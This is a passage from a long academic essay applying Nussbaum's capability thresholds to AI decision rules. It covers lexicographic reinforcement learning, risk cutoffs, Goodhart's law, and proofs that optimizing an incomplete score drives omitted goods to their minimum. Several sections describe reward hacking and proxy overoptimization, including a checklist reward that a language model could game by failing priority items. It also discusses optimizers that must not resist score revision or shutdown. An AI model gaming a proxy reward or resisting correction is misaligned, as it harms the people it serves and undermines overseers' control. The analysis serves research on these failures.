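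Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower people, except those who threaten a wide range of those objectives. This seems doubtful under an agreement rule, because money and control are useful for almost any goal. Reward models that differ on everything else could still all assign higher reward to acquiring more of both.

### Ways to pick

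Eckersley lists several things an agent can do when its values don't settle a choice, including asking for supervision, choosing at random, looking harder for a clearly better action, and doing nothing. None is ideal, and the best option depends mostly on how often the choice comes up and how much is at stake.

According to Wang, Chang thinks a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for human input. Chang cites the philosopher Bryce Goodman, who sees hard choices as a "hard limit" on machines that make decisions. Wang objects that a self-driving car may face many such choices in a single trip, and that handing each one to the driver would be dangerous.

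Organ allocation avoids this difficulty because people decide once per policy rather than once per organ. The best example is the American lung policy that took effect in March 2023. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, built a tool for exploring the frontier, and the lung committee adopted weights that these researchers had identified as critical points. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, write that the analytical tools for improving such policies have advanced little since computer simulation arrived in 1995.

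Analysts still influence the decision when they defer to people, because a committee that sees a long list of policies will look first at the ones somebody has marked. Papalexopoulos (2022), in *Multi-Objective Optimization for Public Policy*, stresses that many people with a stake in these policies have no technical training, and wants tools that show them the full range of results. That is a good aim, but such tools give their designers considerable influence, and the lung committee's choice of marked values is consistent with that.

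Randomizing is quick, takes little effort, and can be fair, since it gives each option a chance. If half of all livers are allocated under the (8, 4) rule and half under the (5, 7) rule, and the results average, the mixture scores (6.5, 5.5). This beats the (6, 5) compromise on both scores, which no single rule did. But patients may not accept that the rule applied to them was chosen at random. Wang adds that randomizing cuts the link between an agent's reasons and its choice, and so partly releases the agent from responsibility. That matters when allocating a liver, though it hardly would when choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona. The people who decided to use a lottery would still have to answer for that decision.

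The third method is to keep the existing rule unless a rival is better under every acceptable weighting. An agent that does this needs no memory of the options it has turned down, because it switches only to better rules and so nobody can lead it through a series of switches to a worse one. But the outcome then depends too much on the starting point. If a rival had to be better on all ten of ten independent dimensions to replace a rule, about five in six randomly chosen rules would survive against 499 rivals, so whoever benefits from the existing rule would usually keep that benefit. Patients in well-supplied regions could have defended the old system of 11 regions on these grounds.

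Wang thinks people can change what they care about by deliberating, which none of these methods captures. Sartre's student, for example, might deliberate until he actually prefers to fight. According to Wang, no known AI system can revise its objectives in this way, because even systems that modify their own rewards do so under learning rules that people designed. This limitation is the Resolution Problem. Wang states the claim about machines as fact without arguing for it at length. The contrast is also less sharp than it looks, since upbringing and biology shaped the student's way of deliberating too.

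Wang is undecided about whether to build a machine that could do this. This ability might make the machine answerable for its choices, but its goals could also drift away from ours and become harder to track. For liver allocation, the case against building one seems clear. If a system began giving more weight to distance, patients far from donor hospitals would wait longer and have no committee to appeal to.

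## Reinforcement learning with thresholds that come first

A committee can choose a liver policy once, but a system that makes thousands of decisions a day needs a rule it can apply by itself. One possible rule is to secure Nussbaum's thresholds before considering anything else. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) turns the thresholds into mathematical conditions on what an AI system may do to a person. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it more reward. Researchers in that field have separately built agents that give one goal absolute priority over another.

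### A condition that assistance must meet

London and Heidari start from Sen's set of the lives open to a person, given her resources, abilities and social conditions. They rate each life by the access it gives her to the central capabilities. With Nussbaum's list the rating is a vector of ten numbers, and the thresholds form another. If *Q* is the set of lives open to her, *r*(*b*) is the rating of a life *b*, and *θ* is the vector of thresholds, her "real freedom" is

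*Q*\* = all *b* in *Q* for which *r*(*b*) ≥ *θ* in every entry.

Everyone is entitled to a *Q*\* that contains at least one life, so an AI system must never empty it. If having a job and looking after one's children each have their own threshold, a single parent who can do either but not both has an empty *Q*\*.

The condition is deliberately weak, since a system could cut a person's acceptable lives from a hundred to one without violating it. A second condition protects more, because for each of the best lives open to her by her own values, the system must leave her one at least as good. A life counts as one of the best if no other available life dominates it, so the condition applies even if she can't measure her career and her family on one scale.

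A system that only adds options a user cares little about gives her a weak benefit. London and Heidari's example is a smart speaker that saves her from reaching for her phone to play music. The benefit is meaningful if the system improves her real freedom or the best lives open to her.

They contrast this with five kinds of moral failure, most of which they illustrate with a monitoring device in an older woman's home. If her son installs it for her safety even though she cares more about privacy, this is unjustified paternalism. If he threatens to stop helping her unless she accepts it, he is coercing her, and if he hides what it records, he is deceiving her. Exploitation means steering her choices for someone else's material gain. Domination is the general case, in which another person's goals determine what she does, regardless of her own.

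The model has gaps where a designer would most need help. Under its formal definition, a system improves someone's real freedom only if she already has an acceptable life and the system improves on it. Someone below a threshold has no such life, so lifting her over it doesn't count as an improvement. London and Heidari describe such a lift as the most significant kind of benefit, so the omission looks like a slip, and an extra clause would repair it. They also let the thresholds vary with a person's characteristics, because some people with profound disabilities could never reach the usual level. Nussbaum refused to vary the threshold in Sesha's case.

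The conditions provide a test, but an agent that has to act also needs a ranking. They contain no probabilities and don't determine whom to help first. London and Heidari say they do not intend for developers to automate the conditions.

### Comparing vectors entry by entry

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define a ranking that applies thresholds before comparing options. The designer lists the objectives in order of importance and sets a threshold for each except the last. The agent lowers any score above its threshold to that threshold. It then compares two options one objective at a time, in the designer's order, and prefers the option with the higher score on the first objective where they differ.

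Suppose the objectives, in order of priority, are nourishment (threshold 10), schooling (threshold 6) and income, which has no threshold. One option scores (12, 3, 50) and another scores (10, 5, 20). Capping each score at its threshold changes the first option to (10, 3, 50) and leaves the second unchanged. The two then tie on nourishment, and the second wins on schooling, so income is not compared. Under the same order without thresholds, the first option would have won because it scores higher on nourishment.

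*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains when an agent needs a vector like this. Standard decision theory puts four conditions on preferences between gambles. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, came up earlier. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change which is better. Continuity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mix of A and C is exactly as good as B. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences meeting all four conditions can be represented by a single number whose average the agent maximizes.

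Absolute priority violates continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a school year with music lessons, B the same year without them, and C a year in which a child falls below the nutrition threshold. Someone who gives nutrition absolute priority thinks that A is better than B, but that any gamble between A and C is worse than B, however small the chance of C.

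Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if we drop continuity and keep the other three conditions, utility becomes a vector, and the agent compares average vectors entry by entry, in order. No amount of a later entry makes up for a loss in an earlier one, which is one thing Nussbaum wants. But the ordering is still complete, so it can't represent the incomparable liver policies any better than a single score can.

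### Why a huge penalty doesn't do the same job

Keeping one number and making a shortfall infinitely bad is simpler than using a vector, but it can't distinguish a small risk of a shortfall from a large one. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* gives the example of a doctor who can cure a fatal disease with any of three drugs, which have a 0.2, a 0.01 and a 0.00000001 chance of killing the patient. The third is plainly the best, but infinity multiplied by any positive chance is still infinity, so the single number makes all three equally bad. A vector avoids this because its first entry records the chance of death, which differs for each drug.

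Another method is to compress the less important value into a narrow range. If the score is the number of people above the threshold plus a second value compressed to between 0 and 1, no gain in the second value can make up for one person falling below the threshold. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) similarly uses a compressing function to put permitted actions ahead of the agent's own value. Smith discusses a version in which each further headache counts half as much as the last, so that no number of headaches adds up to a death. The drawback is that the model values different people's wellbeing differently.

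When outcomes are uncertain, the squeezed score no longer gives absolute priority to meeting the threshold. A 10 per cent chance of one more person falling below the threshold lowers the average score by 0.1, but raising the squeezed value from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.2, which outweighs that loss.

### Safety first

Hausner's theorem leaves open how many entries the vector needs. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom, Safety First, under which two are enough. Under this axiom, one outcome is unsafe, and any gamble with some chance of it is worse than any gamble with none. The first entry of the utility vector is the probability of staying safe, minus 1, and the second reflects how good the safe outcomes are on average.

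They illustrate this with an agent planning four steps. The map has green, red and blue states, and each move out of one of them carries a 0.1 chance of disaster. One such move leaves a 0.9 chance of safety, and two leave 0.81. From the green state, the agent goes left because that way is safer, although going right offers a high reward. It would still go left if that reward were a million times larger. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the reward.

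The axiom suits dangers like explosions better than it suits capabilities. It treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad, and in the version for sequences of events, nothing that happens after an unsafe outcome changes the score. If "unsafe" meant that a child had fallen below the nutrition threshold, the agent would have no reason to feed her the next day, or to feed anyone else. Nussbaum's minimum has the same gap, since it doesn't rank the societies that fail it. The general theory allows the designer to fix this, for example by making the first entry the total shortfall, but the designer then has to specify how to measure that shortfall.

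### How this differs from a limit on risk

Engineers more often maximize one reward under constraints, such as keeping the average risk of a serious shortfall at or below 2 per cent. Suppose a clinic's planning system must choose between two treatments under this limit. The cautious treatment has no risk and a benefit of 10, while the ambitious one has a 4 per cent risk and a benefit of 30. The constrained system maximizes the average benefit by tossing a coin to choose each patient's treatment, which gives an average risk of 2 per cent and an average benefit of 20. An agent that puts safety first gives every patient the cautious treatment.

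Suppose that half the people who come to the clinic are healthy and need no treatment. They bring the average risk down, so the constrained system can give the ambitious treatment to every sick patient. A sick person's risk therefore depends on how many healthy people are in the average. Nussbaum rules out averaging across people for this kind of reason. A separate limit for each patient would solve that problem, although the system would still choose treatments by coin toss.

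Shakerinava and colleagues trace the contrast to the axioms each kind of agent violates. Constrained agents violate independence and continuity, while agents with lexical priorities violate only continuity. Under a standard assumption about discounting, agents with lexical priorities always have a policy that involves no randomness and is best from every starting point.

A third kind of agent subtracts a fixed penalty for risk. In another example from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent must reach a target beyond an unsafe region. With a penalty, it cuts through part of the region because the path is shorter. An agent that puts safety first goes around the region, as would one under a constraint that allowed no risk. The researchers acknowledge that their approach suits only goals that nobody should trade off, that such goals may be uncommon, and that a well-chosen single reward may be enough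 when the environment is known and fixed.

### What learning agents have managed

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents two families of algorithms for learning such priorities. In the first, the agent estimates how much of each reward every action will eventually bring. It keeps the actions within a small tolerance of the best on the first reward, then narrows those down by the second, and so on. In the second family, the agent adjusts its whole policy to increase the first reward and, more slowly, the next, while keeping the first near the level it has reached.

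The first family provably converges on a policy with the right priorities, but under conditions that are hard to meet in practice. The tolerance has to be smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions, which is usually unknown beforehand. The agent also has to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the harmful ones, and the algorithms don't guarantee safety during learning. This does no harm in a simulator, but a system learning about real school meals would have to withhold some meals.

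Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained algorithms in three simulated tasks, with mixed results. In a grid with unsafe squares, one of their algorithms was the safest but earned no reward, while two others were about as safe as most of the constrained ones and earned the most. At a busy intersection, where the first priority was to avoid collisions, every algorithm crashed about as often as an agent acting at random, but they still learned to reach their destinations more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. It would be a bad way to fail for capabilities, because an agent that couldn't keep people fed would move on to improving their leisure.

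Agents with thresholds go back to work by Zoltán Gábor and colleagues in 1998. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to a simulated car that put safety ahead of traffic rules and comfort. They warned that the original method can produce arbitrarily bad policies, because the agent applies the threshold to each decision separately and may fail to meet a standard it could have met overall.

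Tercan and Prabhu found a further failure in a small maze. The agent's first goal is to reach an exit, and its second is to avoid bad tiles on the way. Suppose the exit is worth 10, the threshold is 10, and each step of delay cuts the value by a tenth. The last step is then worth 10, the one before it 9, and the one before that 8.1. Only the last step meets the threshold, so the agent heads straight for the exit over the bad tiles. If delay doesn't reduce the value, every step is worth 10 because the exit is always still reachable, so the agent never has to go there. A planner could make the same mistake by treating a child's schooling as secured because she can always enrol next year.

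Their own algorithm adjusts the policy towards the most important unmet goal while avoiding changes that would set back the goals above it. In this type of maze, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time. With the two goals reversed, 7 of 10 did. *LPPG-RL* (2025) extends the idea to continuous settings and guarantees a strict order of priority during training. *LexiSafe* (2026) puts safety before reward in offline learning, where the agent learns from recorded data and so doesn't have to try harmful actions itself. Another option is masking, which removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. This puts safety first even during learning, but somebody has to know in advance which actions to forbid.

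### Ten thresholds in one tier

These methods need an order of importance, and Nussbaum's list doesn't have one. If a designer put life first, health second and play ninth, the agent would consider play only when options tied on all eight capabilities above it. That might never happen. Claims to life are insatiable in Stein's sense, so options would hardly ever tie on life.

The obvious remedy is to put all ten thresholds in one top tier and everything above them in a second. The agent then needs a rule for combining ten shortfalls into one entry. Here are three plans, with each shortfall given as a percentage of the threshold:

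| | Health | Schooling | Play | Number of shortfalls | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Plan 2 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 2 | 50 | 25 |
| Plan 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3 | 60 | 20 |

Counting the shortfalls favours Plan 1, adding them up favours Plan 2, and looking only at the largest favours Plan 3. Lexical priority prevents income and comfort from compensating for a shortfall in health, but it doesn't settle which of these rules to use within the tier, and the same choice was left open for the poverty index.

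Some recent systems rely on counts of norm violations or passed checklist items. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that follows social norms. The agent first minimizes the expected number of violations, counting each one equally, and considers its reward last. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas with a reward the paper calls lexicographic. Its checklist has five primary items, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. If an idea passes at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items passed. Otherwise, the reward is the number of items passed on the whole list.

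As written, that formula does not give the primary items priority. An idea that passes all five gets 5, while an idea that passes only three of them and all four secondary items gets 7. The second clause is meant to give the model more to learn from early in training, but it also lets the model score higher by failing two primary items.

Leximin is a more principled way to combine shortfalls. It selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest, breaking ties by the second largest shortfall, and so on, so it would choose Plan 3. It needs no weights and no fixed order among the ten capabilities, because the one with the largest shortfall always gets priority. This makes it the closest match to Nussbaum's view among the rules considered here.

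But leximin needs a common scale. If the threshold for life expectancy is 70 years and people reach 60, the shortfall is 14 per cent measured from zero, but 20 per cent measured from UNDP's lower bound of 20 years. The choice of starting point could decide whether life expectancy or schooling counts as further behind. Leximin is also extreme when applied between people. In Stein's example, it would help B, who is worst off, even if B gained only one day and A could have gained 20 years instead.

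### One chance in a hundred thousand

So far the shortfalls have been certain. Suppose instead that a planner has to choose between two ways of supplying school meals:

| | Chance that a pupil falls below the nutrition threshold | Other benefits per pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 1.000% | 100 |
| Supplier B | 0.999% | 10 |

An agent that puts the threshold first chooses B. For every 100,000 pupils, this prevents one shortfall and gives up 9 million units of other benefits. A defender of the thresholds might accept that, but the agent would still choose B if the two options' chances of a shortfall differed by one in a trillion. That difference amounts to less than one expected shortfall among all the people who have ever lived.

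In practice the agent would not know the chances so exactly. To measure a gap of 0.001 percentage points with a standard error no larger than the gap, it would need records of about 200 million pupils for each supplier. With less data, random errors in the estimates would often determine which supplier ranked first, and the other benefits would almost never affect the choice.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) raises this problem for absolute moral rules. In its example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can stop him only by shooting him, and we don't know whether he means to kill them. A rule against intentionally killing the innocent doesn't tell us how sure of his guilt we have to be before we shoot.

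In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) sets out three ways to apply a lexical priority when outcomes are uncertain. If the priority applies at any risk above zero, it determines every decision. For example, a court that must never risk punishing an innocent person could never convict anyone. If the priority applies only when a violation is certain, it almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is to set a cutoff, such as a 1 per cent risk of violation, below which other considerations count.

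Cutoffs produce a paradox of their own, because they can allow each of two actions but forbid doing both. If each action carries an independent 0.9 per cent risk of a shortfall, each is under the limit. Together they carry a risk of 1 − 0.991², or about 1.8 per cent, which is over it.

Absolute priority works better when an agent can tell whether it has complied. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives absolute priority to shutdown instructions, arguing that they avoid much of the ambiguity and uncertainty of broader requirements such as being harmless. Compliance with capability thresholds is much harder to judge. It is hard to observe whether a woman has enough practical reason or affiliation, and even harder to predict how a policy will change either.

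### Slack and cutoffs

Engineers usually handle tiny differences by allowing slack. The agent treats every option within a small distance of the safest as tied, then uses the next entry to choose among them. With a slack of 0.1 percentage points, it would choose Supplier A. Tercan and Prabhu use a journey to explain how slack differs from a threshold. "At most 20 per cent slower than the fastest route" is slack, while "within 30 minutes" is a threshold.

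Because slack depends on the best option available, an option that nobody takes can change the choice. Keep the slack at 0.1 points and consider these plans:

| | Risk of a shortfall | Other benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 1.00% | 10 |
| Plan Y | 1.09% | 50 |
| Plan Z | 0.95% | 0 |

If only X and Y are available, they count as tied on risk, and the agent picks Y. Adding Z lowers the limit from 1.10 to 1.05 per cent. This excludes Y, so the agent picks X, and Z goes unused. Anyone who could add options to the list could steer the agent this way.

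Slack also builds up over a series of decisions. By Li and Czarnecki's bound, the total loss can approach *s*/(1 − *γ*) if each decision may fall short of the best by *s* and rewards one step later count for *γ* times as much. With *γ* at 0.99, that is 100 times the slack a designer thought was harmless in a single decision.

A fixed cutoff avoids the problem with Plan Z, and an agent that plans ahead can avoid Huemer's paradox by applying the cutoff to its whole plan. If the cutoff is a 1 per cent risk and the first action carries a risk of 0.9 per cent, later actions can add only about 0.1 per cent. But the result then depends on what counts as one plan. A system that runs for decades under one plan will reach any fixed cutoff, while one that starts a new plan every morning can take the full 1 per cent risk again each day.

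A cutoff for each person prevents the allowed shortfalls from being concentrated on a few people, but it still permits many. Kerala's meal scheme has more than three million pupils, so limiting each pupil's chance of going without enough food to 1 per cent would allow about 30,000 to go without. Nussbaum's minimum allows no shortfalls, though no real programme could guarantee that.

*Absolutist AI* (2023) objects to a common form of cutoff, in which the agent rounds small risks down to zero. The rounding ignores severity, so a small chance of killing one person and the same chance of killing a billion both count as zero. And when the risks are too large to round down, the agent must take the smallest one no matter what else it gives up, which brings back the problem with the two suppliers. Making the cutoff stricter for worse outcomes could meet the first objection, but somebody would then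 have to choose a rate of exchange between probability and severity.

Smith would count the risk of a shortfall as negligible, whatever its probability, if something quite out of the ordinary would have to go wrong to cause it. Two negligible risks then don't add up to a serious one, because an outcome in which either occurs is no less abnormal than the less abnormal of the two. This is an elegant answer to the paradox, but it is less reassuring for a large programme, where out-of-the-ordinary things happen to somebody every day. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach also defends absolute constraints, arguing that the critics conflate several kinds of theory that handle risk differently.

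### When the thresholds can't all be met

A constrained agent has nothing to choose if no option satisfies all its constraints. *LPPG-RL* gives this as a reason to rank constraints by priority. Nussbaum's poor family faced this problem before the school meals, because no plan provided both enough food and schooling. An agent without a ranking would report that the problem had no solution. That report would be true, and it resembles Nussbaum's tragic question, but the family would still have to choose a plan.

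Tercan and Prabhu describe a procedure for ordered constraints. The agent first looks for a plan that meets the most important constraint, then for one that also meets the second, and continues until it can't add another. With ten thresholds, it searches at most ten times. If food ranks above schooling, the child goes to work, whereas the reverse order sends her to class hungry. The procedure gives a definite answer in either case, and if it reports where it stopped, people know which claim remains unmet.

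If the third threshold is out of reach, the agent gets as close to it as it can and uses the seven after it only to break ties, even if it could have met all seven with little sacrifice. A designer could tell the agent to skip the unreachable threshold and continue down the list, but the people who fell short on that capability would then get no help with it, although many of them might have been brought closer to the threshold.

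A method can also order constraints by the size of their shortfalls. Tercan and Prabhu describe an earlier method, by Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya, for agents whose constraints have no order of importance. When the constraints conflict, it ignores the most violated ones until it can find a direction that improves the rest. Applied to capabilities, this method would first ignore whoever was furthest below a threshold, though it may be a reasonable way to keep a robot learning.

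## What happens to the goods a score leaves out

Every rule so far ranks options by what somebody has measured. UNDP's Human Development Index leaves out political freedom, and its poverty index leaves out friendship, play and safety from violence. A person reading either index can allow for what is missing, but an optimizer that has only the score cannot. When a missing good competes with the scored ones for money or time, the optimizer raises the score by shifting those resources away from the missing good.

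### Four ways a measure fails

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The broader version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, dates from the 1990s. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that can produce the effect and often occur together.

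Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. Suppose a ministry surveys child nutrition in 1,000 villages and wants to copy the best one. Each village's score is its true level plus some sampling error, so the village at the top is probably both good and lucky. If true levels and errors both follow bell curves,

expected true level = average + (score − average) × *V*ₜ / (*V*ₜ + *V*ₑ),

where *V*ₜ is the variance of the true levels and *V*ₑ is the variance of the errors. With an average of 50 and equal variances, a village that scores 80 has an expected true level of 65. No inexact measure avoids this, but the top village is still the best bet. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the problem becomes serious when very large errors are more common than very large true differences. Among the highest scores, a higher score then goes with a worse true level.

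Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a system outside the range where people had seen the measure work. Among underfed children, a higher body weight usually means better nourishment, but a planner that kept maximizing weight would make them obese. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

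In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. Children with many books at home tend to read well, partly because parents who read also buy books. A programme that delivers books to every home raises the measure but may improve children's reading much less.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. Schools paid for each enrolled pupil have a reason to keep children on the register after they leave. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, which may be legend, the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

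### Why the omitted goods fall to their minimum

In these examples, somebody tried to measure the good. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens to goods that nobody included in the score.

In their model, the world has *L* attributes that people value, and more of each is better. Resources are limited and having more of any attribute uses them up, so only some combinations are possible. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. People's true utility depends on all *L* attributes, while the score depends on only *J* of them and rises with each. An optimizer changes the world gradually, getting as close as it can to the highest possible score.

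If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the process has settled in a state where an omitted attribute, say friendship, is above its minimum.
2. Reduce friendship slightly. The score stays the same, and some resources become free.
3. Spend those resources on a scored attribute. The score rises.
4. The original state therefore didn't have the highest possible score, so the process could not have settled there.

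This argument doesn't rely on people's true utility. It holds whether or not capabilities share a common scale, so a designer can't rebut it by claiming that they do.

How bad the result is overall depends on how much the omitted attributes matter and how far they can fall. A second theorem shows that the loss has no limit if, for every level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and that the available resources allow is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to produce this pattern.

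In the proof, a possible state is tolerable if its utility is at or above a chosen level. The tolerable states form a closed and bounded set, so one of them has the highest score. From that state, lowering an omitted attribute slightly to raise a scored one produces a state that scores higher than any tolerable state, so the new state must be intolerable. An optimizer that keeps approaching the highest possible score will eventually pass the best tolerable score, and utility will then be below the chosen level. This works for any level, however low, provided that the omitted attribute has enough room to fall.

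### Eight capabilities out of ten

Suppose a government can spend 100 units of money on Nussbaum's ten capabilities. Each capability's level is the square root of the money it receives, so each additional unit raises it less. The true total is the sum of the ten levels. The government's planning system scores only eight of them, leaving out practical reason and affiliation because they are hard to observe. At the start, the government gives each capability 9 units and leaves 10 unspent.

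| Stage | Money for each scored capability | Money for each omitted capability | Score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 9 | 24.0 | 30.0 |
| Unspent money used | 10.25 | 9 | 25.6 | 31.6 |
| First transfer | 11.5 | 4 | 27.1 | 31.1 |
| Second transfer | 12.25 | 1 | 28.0 | 30.0 |
| Last transfer | 12.5 | 0 | 28.3 | 28.3 |

The score rises at every stage. The true total rises while the system spends idle money, then falls and ends below its starting level. The last transfer adds 0.3 to the score and removes the remaining 2 points of practical reason and affiliation.

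The overall loss looks modest because a sum lets eight capabilities make up for two that have fallen to zero. Nussbaum denies that they can. If the true total instead adds the logarithms of the levels, which allows less compensation, it starts at 11.0. It loses 4.6 each time both omitted capabilities fall to a tenth of their current levels. The other eight together can never contribute more than 10.1, so the total can fall without limit, as in the second theorem.

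### What a better formula can protect

Better weights don't help the omitted capabilities. If the designer doubles the weight on health, the system spends about 36 units on health, 9 on each of the other seven scored capabilities, and still nothing on practical reason or affiliation. A geometric mean rewards balance, but only among the eight scored capabilities, so the plan that maximizes it is the last row of the table.

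Discarding dominated options leads to the same mistake. The last row dominates all the others on the eight scored levels, so a system that used this rule would keep only the worst plan.

Thresholds can protect the omitted capabilities better, because the theorems apply only to scores that always rise with each scored attribute. Suppose the designer caps the score for each of the eight scored capabilities at a threshold level of 3. The starting plan already meets all eight thresholds, so the system gains nothing by taking money from the two omitted capabilities. But it gains nothing by leaving the money there either, and meeting thresholds of 3.5 would require 98 of the 100 units, leaving only 2 for the omitted capabilities. If the designer adds a second tier that rewards income above the thresholds, the system again has an incentive to take money from the omitted capabilities.

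Scoring all ten capabilities removes the guarantee of harm but not the possibility. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies scores that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. It shows that every state on the Pareto frontier maximizes some score of this kind. In the ten-capability example, the frontier includes spending all 100 units on a single capability, which gives a true total of 10 when the best possible is 31.6. The paper's own example is a restaurant's AI agent whose objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, and which gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

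Cross and colleagues prove only that such scores exist, and stress that they haven't shown how likely training is to produce one. But wrong trade-off rates are fairly common. The Human Development Index includes both health and income, yet its formula implies a value of $37 for a year of life in South Sudan.

### When maximizing a score does no harm

The main reply to the theorem comes from the philosopher Sven Neth, who points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that compactness doesn't guarantee that things will get worse, because the omitted attributes may already be close to their minimum. If the government in the example had started with 7 units for each capability, maximizing the incomplete score would have raised the true total from 26.5 to 28.3, though a larger increase was possible.

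Compactness is also too strict because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible value. A bad score can still do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. Together with the first theorem, this implies that maximizing the score eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. The condition needs only comparisons with the present, so the ranking of states can be incomplete. This makes it a much better fit for capabilities than the original condition. Someone who can't say how many years of schooling political freedom is worth can still judge that a country with no political freedom would be worse than her own.

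Neth acknowledges that these results concern the long run and don't show how fast the decline will be. A planner might improve people's lives for decades before harming them, or it might do harm at once.

The model also assumes that less of one good always frees resources for the others, which isn't true of fertile functionings. If children learn better when they have friends, a system that scores only schooling has a reason to protect their friendships as far as these help with schoolwork, but no reason to protect the friendships of people too old for school.

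### Holding the rest still, or changing the score

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to forbid the optimizer from changing anything the score leaves out. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, provided the score values the included attributes correctly when the others do not change. In the example, the system would spend the idle 10 units on the eight scored capabilities and stop at a true total of 31.6, which is almost exactly the best possible. But the system would have to hold constant many things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried penalizing all large changes to the world, but such a penalty would also discourage a programme as ambitious as Kerala's school meals.

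The other remedy is for people to watch what happens and replace the score at regular intervals, or switch the system off. Without further assumptions, this achieves nothing, because an optimizer could destroy much of an omitted good for a tiny gain in the score before anyone reacted. The safest policy would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimizer, which never sacrifices an omitted good without using the resources this frees.

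People should then score the attributes where another unit of resources does the most good, which the paper calls the most sensitive attributes. Close to the current state, any rise in this score is a real improvement. In the example, once each scored capability has 10.25 units, another unit would do slightly more good if spent on practical reason or affiliation. At that point, people should add those two to the score and drop two others.

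The guarantee holds only if the system changes the world slowly compared with how fast people revise the score, and only if it doesn't resist the revisions. It also stops applying when the most valuable omitted attribute is as sensitive as the scored ones. Combining the two remedies removes this last limit. If people always score just the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system holds everything else constant, the process converges on the best possible state.

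Neth objects that revising the score requires people to know how sensitive every attribute is, including the ones they left out because they couldn't measure them. If they knew that much, they would hardly need a proxy. This is a strong objection to the guarantee, but a weaker one to the practice of revising, because people can notice that a new capability deserves attention without measuring any sensitivities, as they did in Sen's example of the internet in India. The theorem also strengthens Sen's case against a permanent list, because an optimizer can raise its score by using up whatever capability the list omits.

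### What happens with learned reward models

Just as poverty indices use functionings as proxies for capabilities, developers of language models use a reward model as a proxy for people's judgment. A reward model is a network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which of two answers they would prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well, or select such answers from its output.

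In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiment on what happens when a proxy score is optimized too far. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by generating *n* answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest.

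In both cases, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For the best of *n* answers, the gold score followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. By this formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

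Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The improvement in the gold score grew roughly in proportion to

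√min(log *M*, *K*),

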